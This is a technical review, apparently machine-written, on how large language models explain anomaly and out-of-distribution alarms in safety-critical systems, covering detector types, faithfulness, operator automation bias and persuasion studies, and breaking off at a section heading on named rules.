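# Language-model explanations of anomaly and out-of-distribution alarms in safety-critical systems

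## Detectors, alarms and what an explanation of one can mean

An anomaly detector compares the inputs a system receives with a model of what is normal for it, and raises an alarm when the two differ by too much. Engineers fit detectors to pumps, turbines, vehicles and computer networks, and also to machine-learning models, whose accuracy tends to fall on inputs unlike their training data. Most detectors output a number, and an alarm means only that the number has crossed a threshold. An operator who must decide whether to stop a pump or take over from an autopilot usually wants to know more, so some designs now add a large language model that receives a record of the alarm and writes a sentence or two giving the reason. The language model in this role is the *explainer*, and whatever it receives from the detector's side (a score, a list of features, a violated rule) is the *detector evidence*.

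It is harder than it looks to tell whether an explanation of an alarm is right, partly because detectors measure different things and partly because "right" can have several meanings.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". It formally identifies anomalies as the points where p(x), the probability density of normal data, is very low. Engineers rarely know p(x) for a real machine, so they estimate it from recordings of normal running or build a function that is easier to compute and ranks inputs in roughly the same order. The result is an anomaly score s(x). A common choice is s(x) = −log p(x), using the estimated density, so that the score grows as the input gets rarer. The detector raises an alarm whenever s(x)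 ≥ τ, where τ is a set threshold.

A false alarm occurs when a normal input scores above the threshold τ, and a missed anomaly occurs when an anomalous input scores below it. Raising τ reduces false alarms but misses more anomalies, so where to set it depends on how serious each error is. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a screening test for thyroid disease, where they want almost no missed cases and accept more false alarms because further clinical tests can clear the healthy patients. A fraud office with staff for a fixed number of cases a day would instead send through only its highest-scoring ones. Any true answer to "why was this flagged?" therefore includes the choice of threshold, since another plant with a higher threshold might not flag the same reading.

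An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different distribution than the data a model learned from. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who work on detecting runways in camera images during landing, distinguish covariate shifts from semantic shifts. In a covariate shift, the weather, lighting or sensor changes how the data looks, but the content stays the same. In a semantic shift, the content is new, such as a class of object absent from training. Researchers use the terms differently. Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "anomaly" for covariate shifts and "OOD" for semantic ones, whereas Ruff and colleagues treat anomalies, outliers and novelties alike because the methods for finding them are essentially the same.

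Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by one of them, Joris Guerin, note that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for error in the monitored model. This matters more to an explainer than the naming does. A runway detector may handle a strange image well and fail on an ordinary one, so a sentence such as "the runway estimate is probably wrong" adds a claim that the alarm does not contain.

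### What different detectors measure

Distance-based detectors score a new input by its distance from the nearest stored normal examples. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes a variant, the local outlier factor, which compares how densely packed the data are around the input with how densely packed they are around its neighbours. Distances depend on the units used. Unless someone rescales both measurements, a pressure in pascals will outweigh a temperature in degrees, and the apparent reason for an alarm may just be the choice of units.

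Density-based detectors estimate how probable the input is under normal conditions. Kernel density estimation, the textbook method, places a small bump on every training example and adds up the heights of the bumps at the new input. The detector raises an alarm when the total is low.

Reconstruction detectors usually use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on normal data should rebuild normal inputs well and others badly, so the detector uses the rebuilding error as the anomaly score. For time series, a detector can instead predict the next readings and score the difference between prediction and measurement. Both versions can miss an anomaly because the model sometimes reproduces it quite accurately.

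Rule-based monitors come from an older engineering tradition. Experts analyse the hazards and write down the conditions that must hold for safe operation, and the monitor checks them. When an alarm goes off, the violated rule is already an explanation in words. Dario and colleagues point out that this works when people can measure the relevant states and formalise the hazards, but gets very difficult for camera images. A rule about a neuron's activation would mean little to a safety engineer. Learned detectors can monitor such inputs, but their alarms need an explainer.

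Another family of detectors collects a window of data and tests whether the window as a whole, rather than any single input, resembles the training data. SafeML (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020), proposed for monitoring classifiers, is a good example because its alarms are easy to misdescribe.

During training, SafeML stores an empirical cumulative distribution function for each feature and each class: a curve that gives, for every value, the fraction of training examples at or below it. In operation a buffer fills with new inputs, the classifier labels them, and SafeML computes the same curves for the buffered data. It then measures how far apart the old and new curves are. One of the measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

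D = max over x of |F_training(x) − F_buffer(x)|

*Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) describes a workflow in which the system keeps relying on the classifier when the distance is small, can request more data when it is slightly over the threshold, and takes another action, such as handing over to a human operator, when it is large. SafeML's original workflow left the user to set the threshold. *Keep your Distance* suggests starting from the distance between misclassified test examples and a sample of the training data.

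Suppose half of all training temperatures were at or below 70 °C, but only a fifth of the last 1,500 readings are. That gap of 0.3 may well be enough for an alarm, even though the recent readings could all be within the range seen in training. It would be correct to explain the alarm as "Temperatures over the last 1,500 readings ran higher than in training". "Reading 1,412 was flagged because its temperature was 84 °C" would be false even if the temperature was measured accurately, because the alarm was based on the readings as a group.

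An explanation of a SafeML alarm can also claim more than the method measures. SafeML compares features one at a time within each class, so if pressure stops following temperature while each keeps its usual spread, the distances may not change. An explanation that blames a broken relation between the two would therefore be unsupported. So would one that blames the classifier's "confusion", because *Q-SafeML* (Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos, 2025) describes SafeML as working on data distributions alone, without direct reference to the classifier's internals. Aslansefat and colleagues themselves note that some classifiers tolerate a shifted distribution. The absence of an alarm also needs careful interpretation. In their demonstration on network traffic, with a sliding window of 1,500 samples, one class had so few samples that it made no meaningful difference to the distance. The explanation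 method SMILE borrows SafeML's distance measures, but according to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) it explains particular classifications, which are different from SafeML alarms.

### Why an alarm is harder to explain than a classification

An image classifier that labels a picture "cat" has been trained on thousands of labelled examples each of cats and of other things. Explaining the label means explaining why "cat" scored higher than alternatives such as "dog", and an explanation can point to the features of the picture that raised one score above the other.

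A typical anomaly detector isn't trained to recognise particular faults, because faults are rare and labelled examples are rarer. Ruff and colleagues observe that even where labelled anomalies exist, they seldom represent everything that could go wrong. The detector instead learns what normal operation looks like and treats all departures from it alike, so a cracked impeller and a blocked inlet may give the same score. It has no internal representation of either fault. If an explanation names one, the name came from another source, such as the language model's general knowledge, a maintenance manual or a library of past failures. The training data can also mislead. If a machine was already wearing out, unnoticed, while engineers recorded the "normal" data, the detector learns wear as normal, and a repair could set off the alarm.

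Two detectors can also flag the same input for different reasons. Ruff and colleagues took an image of a handwritten 1 and inverted the pixels in two vertical stripes, one on the left and one on the right. Three detectors all separated images with this corruption from clean ones perfectly. The researchers then traced which pixels drove each detector's score. Kernel density estimation responded to the stripes and to parts of the digit. A one-class network, which measures distance in a learned feature space, responded strongly to vertical edges. An autoencoder's pixel map resembled the one for kernel density estimation but included spurious patches in the corners of the image. "The stripes are inverted" correctly describes the image, but it is an incomplete account of each detector's decision and a rather misleading one for the one-class network.

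Maps like these are the most common input to an explainer. A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for how much, and in which direction, it moved the detector's score; engineers use SHAP values most. In the digit experiment, Ruff and colleagues rewrote the density detector as an equivalent small neural network, in which the score depends mainly on the distance to the closest training examples. They then traced the score back to those examples and divided it among the pixels that contributed most to the distance. The resulting map shows which parts of the image account for most of its distance from the nearest normal examples.

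More than one network can be equivalent to the same detector, and Ruff and colleagues acknowledge that the attribution depends on which one they choose, so an attribution should not be read as a measurement. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call such maps claims about which parts of the input mattered. These claims need testing, for instance by removing the cited features and running the model again. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that the maps assume features contribute independently of one another. That assumption fails in a machine where low flow matters only when pressure is high, and a single number per feature then hides the combination that set off the alarm.

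### The chain from detector to reader

The detector scores an input and raises an alarm. Some method, such as an attribution method, turns that decision into detector evidence, and the explainer turns the evidence into text for a person to read. This process raises three questions: whether the text matches the evidence, whether the evidence matches what the detector did, and whether the cause named in the text is the real one.

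The answers are independent of each other. For example, a pump might have sensors for vibration, flow and outlet temperature, and the explainer might attribute an alarm to a worn bearing.

| What goes wrong | What moved the score | What the evidence lists | What the text says | What was wrong with the pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text does not match evidence | Vibration | Vibration | Temperature set off the alarm; the bearing is worn | Worn bearing |
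| Evidence does not match detector | Flow | Vibration | Vibration set off the alarm; the bearing is worn | Worn bearing |
| Stated cause is false | Vibration | Vibration | Vibration set off the alarm; the bearing is worn | Nothing: the vibration sensor had come loose |

In the first two rows, a mechanic opens the pump, finds the worn bearing and reports that the explanation was right, so repair records alone would never expose either failure. The explanation in the last row would pass any test that compares the text with the evidence or the evidence with the detector, because the detector did respond to vibration. The checks also take different amounts of work. Anyone holding the text and the evidence can compare the two. Comparing the evidence with the detector requires running the detector again on altered inputs, and finding out what was wrong with the pump requires sending someone to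 look.

### Faithful, plausible, correct about the cause

Jacovi and Goldberg give the standard definitions of plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces human readers, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. The definition of faithfulness also applies when that process is only a distance calculation: a faithful explanation of an alarm describes what made the score cross the threshold. In the pump example, this requires the text to match the evidence and the evidence to match the detector.

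An explanation is *correct about the cause* when it names the real fault or change in the world, regardless of what the detector responded to. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which covers models that answer questions about images, similarly warns against confusing faithfulness with giving the true argument for the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that a model can be wrong while the explanation faithfully reports how it went wrong. Such an explanation can be the most useful kind for a safety engineer because it shows what to fix.

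Plausibility answers none of the three questions. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg single out an arrangement much like the one at issue here, in which a separate component writes text about another model's decision, as plausible without any guarantee of faithfulness. Their example was a generator trained on human-written explanations. A language model that receives detector evidence is better placed because it has that evidence to report, but nothing in the arrangement ensures that it does so accurately. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, such text can distort a sound attribution by reading too much into it, leaving parts out, or making up causal claims.

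Asking operators whether an explanation seems right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Better performance with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg show why with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, although the highlights contain no information about how the model decided.

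How to measure faithfulness is less settled than how to define it. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be strictly faithful, since it has to simplify, and they call for assessing degrees of faithfulness on particular models and regions of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measurement as an open problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Faithfulness is easier to check for simpler detectors. A rule-based monitor's decision consists entirely of the violated rule, so checking an explanation against it is almost routine. Most of the difficulty arises with deep detectors on images and long sensor records.

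### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It starts from a claim such as "this aircraft can use the camera system for landing in these conditions" and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, an analysis or an operating record to support. Farhad and colleagues expect such an argument to be very specific to its application and to combine many measures and assumptions, some from development and some from operation. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) places the detector in operation, as a run-time monitor that checks for outliers, distribution shifts and failures after offline testing and verification.

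What an alarm means depends partly on the conditions specified for the system. Aviation regulators use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a machine-learning component is meant to work. Dario and colleagues separate inputs outside that domain from inputs that fall inside it but outside the distribution of the training data. An alarm of the first kind suggests that someone is using the system outside its intended conditions, while one of the second kind suggests a gap in the training data. Such a gap is a problem for the safety case, which includes the claim that the system works in those conditions. A single OOD score may not distinguish the two kinds, so an explainer that picks one without further evidence is guessing.

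An explanation in a safety case supports a particular claim, and the checks that matter depend on that claim. If the claim is that the operator learns which sensor the detector reacted to, the text must match the evidence and the evidence must match the detector. If the claim is that the operator learns which part has failed, the stated cause must be true. In the example of the loose vibration sensor, an explainer could pass every check on the first claim and still fail the second.

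## What a wrong explanation can lead an operator to do

A hazard analysis lists how part of a system can fail and traces each failure to the harm it could cause. Engineers do this for pumps and for the detectors that monitor them. The explainer needs its own hazard analysis, because a wrong explanation can send a mechanic to the wrong machine even when the detector works perfectly. The harm comes from what the operator does, or fails to do, after reading the explanation, so the analysis has to trace each error to that action or omission.

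### True and false alarms, right and wrong explanations

Here an alarm is true if the machine has a fault that needs attention, and false otherwise. A detector that flags a pump on an unusually cold morning may be working as intended, but the alarm is still false because there is nothing to repair. An explanation is right if it identifies the correct cause. These definitions give four cases, but a wrong explanation of a true alarm has two rows in the table because dismissing a fault and locating it in the wrong place lead to different actions.

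| Alarm | Explanation | What the operator is likely to do | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Right | Deals with the fault | The repair prevents further damage |
| True | Wrong: "sensor noise" | Clears the alarm and keeps the machine running | The fault gets worse and nobody is looking for it |
| True | Wrong: blames another subsystem | Sends the crew to a healthy part | The fault continues while the crew thinks it is fixing it |
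| False | Right | Keeps the machine running | Little harm; engineers can add the harmless condition to the training data |
| False | Wrong: a convincing fault story | Stops a healthy machine and has it opened | Lost service, and perhaps a new fault from the repair |

An explanation that leads the operator to dismiss a true alarm will usually do the most harm, because the operator then ignores a problem the detector has already found. The log will also show the alarm as handled, so a later shift has no reason to look again. When an explanation wrongly blames a fault in a healthy machine, the harm depends much more on the machine. Stopping a healthy pump does little harm if a standby pump takes over, but shutting down a healthy aircraft engine in flight removes thrust that the crew may need.

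Wrong explanations also affect how operators respond to later alarms. If mechanics open three healthy pumps in a month because of confident explanations, operators will probably discount the fourth explanation, even if it is right. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites earlier research showing that a system's failures, especially the first, can significantly erode trust in it.

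### A pump with a blocked strainer

Suppose one pump supplies cooling water to a plant and another is on standby. Both draw water through the same strainer, a metal basket that keeps out debris. Sensors on the running pump record vibration, flow and outlet temperature.

Debris slowly blocks the strainer, which lowers the pressure at the pump inlet until vapour bubbles form in the water. The bubbles collapse inside the pump and wear away the impeller, a process called cavitation. Vibration rises by 60%, flow falls by 15%, and the detector raises an alarm. The detector evidence lists vibration as the largest contributor to the score and flow as a smaller one.

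If the explainer writes that the vibration sensor has probably come loose, an operator who has seen loose sensors before may clear the alarm. The impeller keeps wearing, and the plant could lose its cooling water some hours later. If the explainer writes that a bearing is worn, the operator starts the standby pump and a mechanic takes the main one apart. The standby pump draws through the same blocked strainer and begins to cavitate too, while the main pump is in pieces. Both explanations account for the vibration but not for the 15% drop in flow, since a loose vibration sensor cannot reduce the flow and a worn bearing would not normally reduce it that much.

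Now suppose the strainer is clean, and an operator has partly closed a valve downstream of the pump for a planned test. Flow falls again, and vibration rises a little because pumps tend to run roughly far from their design flow. The detector raises an alarm, and an explainer given the same two features moving in the same directions may well write "blocked strainer". The operator then stops the pump and abandons the test unnecessarily. Even an expert could not reliably distinguish these two situations using only the three sensors. A pressure gauge at the inlet would distinguish them, because the pressure there falls when the strainer blocks but not when a downstream valve is closed.

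For this pump, the explainer must not dismiss an alarm unless it has positive evidence that nothing is wrong, such as a second vibration sensor that disagrees with the first. It must include any evidence that conflicts with the cause it names, which here is the flow. When the evidence fits several causes, it must not pick one and should name the check that would distinguish them. It must also correctly state which pump and sensor are involved and whether the reading went up or down. Writing "pump B" for "pump A" could lead someone to stop the only pump that works. Text inside the monitored data can also influence what the explainer writes.

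The order of importance will differ on other machines. In this plant, a needless switch to the standby pump does little harm compared with a loss of cooling, so the explainer's designers should tolerate many unnecessary inspections to avoid one wrongly dismissed alarm.

### Why operators may not check

An operator could detect every wrong explanation in the pump example by checking the flow trend and the inlet gauge. Rules that require human oversight depend on operators making such checks, which people with *automation bias* tend not to do. Romeo and Conti define automation bias as favouring automated recommendations over one's own judgement, even when contradictory and more accurate information is available. Their review covers 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants.

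Research on automation bias distinguishes errors of commission, where people act on a wrong suggestion without checking it against other information, from errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system did not alert them. Opening a healthy pump because of a wrong explanation is an error of commission. When the explainer dismisses a true alarm, the effect is that of an omission, although the standard definition doesn't quite fit because the detector did raise the alarm.

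*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow the system without consulting readily accessible evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they know about that evidence and follow the system anyway. An operator who accepts the explanation "loose sensor" without opening the flow trend shows the weak form. Displaying the flow next to the explanation might be enough to help that operator, but it would not help a colleague who had already seen the flow drop and believed the explanation anyway.

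Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise link automation bias to workload, time pressure and the difficulty of checking the automation. They also found that accurate systems can make the bias worse, because users stop evaluating output that is nearly always right. Experience reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. Improving the explainer may therefore not be enough, because operators may become less likely to notice wrong explanations as they get rarer.

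Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations of a system's output make the system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias, even though they give the user something to check. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. Making users put more effort into verification reduced complacency.

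### Experiments with persuasive text

Several experiments have measured how a language model's fluent arguments affect readers. The closest parallel to explaining away a true alarm is *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 100 commonsense questions and chose one right and one wrong answer for each. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against every answer. The researchers then collected 3,000 plausibility ratings of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared them with ratings that other people had given without any argument.

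An argument against a right answer lowered its average rating by 1.39 points on one set of questions and 1.08 on the other, while an argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by only 0.47 and 0.45. The participants needed no special knowledge to judge these answers, and the arguments contained no new evidence about the situation. Palta and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference arises because right answers started with high ratings and had further to fall. Still, if operators respond similarly to arguments about alarms, it could be easier to persuade them to dismiss a true alarm than to believe in a fault that doesn't exist. Dismissing a true alarm is also the more dangerous error for the cooling pump.

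Text can be persuasive without containing false statements. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) asked language models to argue for the second-best answer to 500 commonsense questions. After reading GPT-4's explanations, human raters found the wrong answers more convincing, scoring them 3.53 out of 5 on average, up from 2.96. They also rated the explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. When the researchers used another model to look for persuasive techniques, it detected selective evidence in 79 of 100 GPT-4 explanations. "Vibration has risen sharply, which often happens when a sensor comes loose" is selective in the same way, because each part is true but it omits the falling flow.

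The size of the effect is uncertain. Ajwani and colleagues told the models to convince the reader, which a sensible designer of an alarm explainer would not do, and the models are now old. Claude's explanations moved the average score by only 0.06 points and GPT-3.5's by 0.10. Before raters saw any explanation, scores ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 across the three comparisons, a wider spread than any of the shifts.

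In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed each of 205 participants 40 questions with an answer and an explanation; 10 answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason for the rating. In about 65% of cases the reason was the explanation, and average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

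Fan and colleagues read the second pair of numbers as a sign that knowledge protects people. Knowledgeable participants did tell right answers from wrong ones better, but almost entirely because they trusted the right answers more. Their trust in wrong answers was about the same as everyone else's. This should not reassure an engineer who hopes that experienced operators will reject bad explanations. The findings may not carry over to ordinary explainers, because the researchers designed the explanations to persuade and removed the least trustworthy ones beforehand. The study also measured stated trust, which is not the same as acting on an answer.

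*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most similar to alarm explanation. A language model put into words the decisions of other models, which assessed loan applications and diabetes risk. Nine experts and 11 lay people compared language-model text with fixed templates that reported the same information. For explanations of SHAP values, the experts rated the language model's text 2.35 out of 5 for factual correctness and the templates 4.55.

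Much of the trouble came from the language model misreporting which way a feature pushed the decision. The researchers had flipped a chart's axis so that positive bars pointed towards a good outcome. They told the language model about this, but it sometimes went back to the usual convention. In the pump example, the same mistake would turn a fall in flow from a reason for the alarm into a reason against it. Lay raters gave the language model's SHAP text lower marks for correctness, 3.29 against 3.91, but still preferred it overall. The difference in marks was not statistically significant. Participants often cited fluency, tone and clarity as reasons for their preferences. The sample was small and raters barely agreed about factual correctness, so the exact scores matter less than the preference for text that contained errors.

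### Compared with a bare score

None of this shows that operators would be better off without explanations. An operator who sees only "score 0.93, threshold 0.80" has to guess between a blocked strainer, a worn bearing, a loose sensor and a half-closed valve. If most of the recent alarms were false, the easiest guess is that this one is too. Ignoring alarms is also hazardous, and Romeo and Conti treat under-reliance as the counterpart of automation bias. In both, people's trust doesn't match what the system can do.

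A fair test therefore includes people who receive no explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran such a test with five groups of 25 people. The participants were high-school graduates, and the questions came from a hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, so most could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

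| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

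In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answer were close to guessing, and every kind of explanation improved on that. These results are more favourable than the paper's description of reasoning texts and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative". One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 4. Each group made roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 4-point rise amounts to about four judgements and may be chance. The lower acceptance of wrong answers after arguments on both sides is more suggestive, but it also needs a larger study.

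Users' own ratings would have been a misleading guide to whether an explanation helped. Participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83.0% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation. With the full reasoning text, they judged 55.8% of answers correctly when they found it helpful and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. They also accepted far more answers when they found it helpful (86.7%).

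Two-sided explanations fit a proposal by Herrewijnen and colleagues that people treat a language model's explanations as arguments to weigh. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so a second argument does not make up for bad evidence. Two-sided explanations may also do harm when the alarm is true. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, showing arguments on both sides lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.75 and 0.65 points. An operator who reads a case for "blocked strainer" and a case for "nothing wrong" might take longer to act when the strainer is blocked.

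Other studies give mixed results on whether explanations improve decisions. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust another party, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations improved accuracy by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%. In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2025) combined earlier experiments and found that people did better with an explainable AI system, but that the explanations were not the decisive reason. Haag's later meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), compares explained AI support with unaided decisions across 4,589 participants and notes that individual studies had reported effects ranging from positive to negative.

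Whether an explainer reduces the number of missed faults in a particular plant depends on a few rates. Let d be the share of true alarms that operators wrongly dismiss when they see only a score. With an explainer, let e be the share of true alarms that it explains away, a the chance that an operator accepts such an explanation, and b the chance that an operator dismisses a true alarm despite a sound explanation. The share of true alarms dismissed is then

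e × a + (1 − e) × b

and, as long as a is larger than b, the explainer helps when

e < (d − b) / (a − b)

In an invented example, operators dismiss 10% of true alarms when they see only an anomaly score, 3% when they also see a sound explanation, and 60% when the explainer recommends dismissal. The explainer then reduces missed faults as long as it recommends dismissing fewer than about 12% of true alarms. At 5%, operators would dismiss about 6 true alarms in 100 instead of 10, about half of those 6 on the explainer's recommendation. In a plant where operators miss only 4% without the explainer, the limit falls to less than 2%. The same explainer could therefore make a poorly staffed plant safer and a well-run one more dangerous. The formula counts all missed faults equally and leaves out crews sent to the wrong part, so a real analysis would need to weigh each error by its consequences.

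Tests on faults of known cause can estimate e, but the other rates have to be measured with operators handling alarms. The experiments with exam questions, commonsense answers and loan decisions are no substitute, because operators know their machines better than those participants knew their questions but work under time pressure and may face several alarms at once. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend experiments that compare decisions with and without explanations and record accuracy, time, workload and harmful overrides. For the cooling pump, operators could work through simulated faults, some with only a score and some with an explanation. A few of the true alarms would need explanations that wrongly dismiss them, because a trial with only sound explanations would measure b but not a.

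## Choosing what the language model is given and what it may say

If an explainer's input contains a pump's flow reading but not how that reading affected the detector's score, anything it writes about the effect comes from the language model's general knowledge of pumps. The choice of input therefore determines which statements anyone can trace back to that input, whatever model or prompt the engineers use. The table starts with the design in which the explainer receives the least information about the detector. The designs in the last two rows have no separate explainer.

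| What the text is based on | What the text can be held to | Main cost | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flagged input and the fact of the alarm | The readings | One model call per alarm | Inventing a reason for the alarm |
| Feature attributions | The listed features, with their values, signs and sizes | Extra computation for each alarm | Treating a contribution to the score as a cause |
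| Named rules that the input violated | Rule identifiers, severity and duration | Engineers must write and maintain the rules | Naming a fault or attack that the rules cannot single out |
| A counterfactual | The detector's decision on the changed input | A search for each alarm | Reading the changed value as the cause, or as the repair |
| The detector's own labels | A fixed list of labels | Labelled examples of each kind | Forcing a new fault under an old label |
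| A language model that does the detecting | The input, and a score if there is one | A model call for every input | Taking the model's account of itself as a record of its decision |

### Only the input and the alarm

The simplest explainer receives only the flagged readings and a message that a detector flagged them. It can describe the readings and suggest what might be wrong with the machine, but it can only guess why the detector raised the alarm. For example, different detectors flagged Ruff and colleagues' striped digit for different reasons. An explainer that sees only the image and the alarm will give the same explanation whichever detector raised it, apart from random variation. That explanation may fit one detector, but it cannot be faithful to all of them.

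The language model's guess about the cause may still be correct, just as a mechanic can often diagnose a pump without knowing how its alarm works. The designer should present the guess as a list of possible causes. This is still risky, because a prompt such as "why is this anomalous?" implies that something is wrong, and some alarms are false.

*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that varies how much information a language model receives. The benchmark contains 215 recordings of a cloud-storage system. The researchers know the true cause of the problem in some of them because they deliberately disconnected disks, isolated servers or killed storage software. They give the model only the recording, or also tell it that there is an anomaly, or also tell it which components are affected.

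The input alone is hard to give to a language model, because each recording holds 171 measurements taken about 1,021 times, or some 175,000 numbers. Stanzione and colleagues therefore supply summary statistics, an image with one panel per measurement, or a description of that image by the same language model. The shortest failures last one minute in an 18-hour recording, so a summary could easily omit them. The model's explanation would then be a guess based on data that no longer contain the failure.

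Early work often resembled this design. The explanation systems in Xu and Ding's 2024 survey were for video and robots. One of them, Holmes-VAD, selects video frames with high anomaly scores and has a language model explain them, but the model gets no information about why those frames scored highly. Another, AnomalyRuler, derives rules from a few normal examples and bases its explanations on them. Later work on industrial plants and computer networks gives the language model more explicit evidence, in the form of attributions or the identifiers of particular rules.

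### Feature attributions

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes an attribution design for finding money mules, people who pass stolen money through their bank accounts. A classifier scores each account, and SHAP divides the score among 280 features. The language model receives the name, value, contribution and direction of each of the ten features with the largest contributions. The prompt forbids it to mention other features and requires it to name the features behind each warning sign it describes.

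Anyone can check such a text against its ten rows of data, but those rows are only a selection. If the other 270 features together moved the score more than these ten, the phrase "the alarm was mainly due to" would be unfounded, even if the text reported its rows accurately. If an extra row gave the combined contribution of the omitted features, the explanation could then indicate how complete its reason is.

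The text also has to be specific to the alarm. A sample explanation in *Interpretable Anomaly-Based DDoS Detection in AI-RAN with XAI and LLMs* (2025), a paper on attacks that flood a network with traffic, attributes the decision to "temporal network traffic features over 3 time steps", which would be true of every alarm from that detector.

Some prompts require information that the attributions don't contain. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) use SHAP and LIME to explain a classifier of power-grid faults. LIME fits a simple model around one input and reports that model's weights. They prompt the language model for five bullet points, including one on "concerning patterns or biases". The contributions of six features to one decision cannot show whether a classifier is biased, so a language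 model that fills in this bullet has to draw on something else.

Nanduri and colleagues report a fidelity of 1.00 and a stability of 0.998, but both numbers describe the SHAP values and neither describes the language model's text. Their fidelity measures how closely a baseline φ₀ plus the contributions φᵢ adds up to the classifier's output f(x):

fidelity = 1 − MSE(f(x), φ₀ + Σφᵢ) / Var(f(x))

MSE is the mean squared error. Exact SHAP values add up to the output by definition, so a score of 1.00 means the approximation was good. Any other division of the same total among the six features would also score 1.00, even one that credited the wrong features.

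Adding up the contributions exposes a mistake in the paper's commentary. For one misclassified input, the baseline of 0.445 and the six contributions sum to about zero, which for this classifier means "no fault". The contributions therefore correctly reflect the classifier's wrong decision. The paper instead interprets them as pointing to a fault, and attributes the apparent mismatch with the classifier's decision to the limits of explanation methods. Since researchers can misread the direction of six numbers, an explainer's prompt should state what positive and negative contributions mean for its detector.

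An explainer's account also depends on which features the attribution method selects. *AXIS*, a master's dissertation (Dutta, 2025), tested this on recordings from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant that researchers attack on purpose. In one attack, the intruder manipulated two chemical sensors, AIT-402 and AIT-502, but the attribution method ranked a different sensor, AIT-201, highest. Given only AIT-201, the language model wrote a confident account of a minor conductivity disturbance and missed the attack. Given the top three sensors, which included both manipulated ones, it identified their large changes as the main problem.

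The first text, which Dutta calls a hallucination, seems to have matched its evidence, because the better explanation also reported a small conductivity change. The attack record does not prove that the attribution was unfaithful, since the detector was an autoencoder and may have had the most trouble reconstructing AIT-201. In that case, the attribution described the detector correctly but led the explainer away from the cause. Passing on several features seems a simple precaution, although one attack is not enough to tell how often it helps. The dissertation's main evaluation does not settle this either, because it used eight attacks for which the top attribution already identified the right component.

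AXIS also retrieves documents for the language model, including plant documentation and a catalogue of 83 techniques for attacking industrial control systems. The plant documentation helps the model describe what a sensor does. The catalogue describes possible attacks, which is not evidence that one took place, and it may make the model more likely to attribute an alarm to an attack than to a fault such as a corroded valve. With selective retrieval, explanations took 16 seconds on average and scored only 1.25 out of 2 for describing the physical consequences. Six non-experts who read a sample still rated it 5.0 out of 5 for trustworthiness.

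### Named rules

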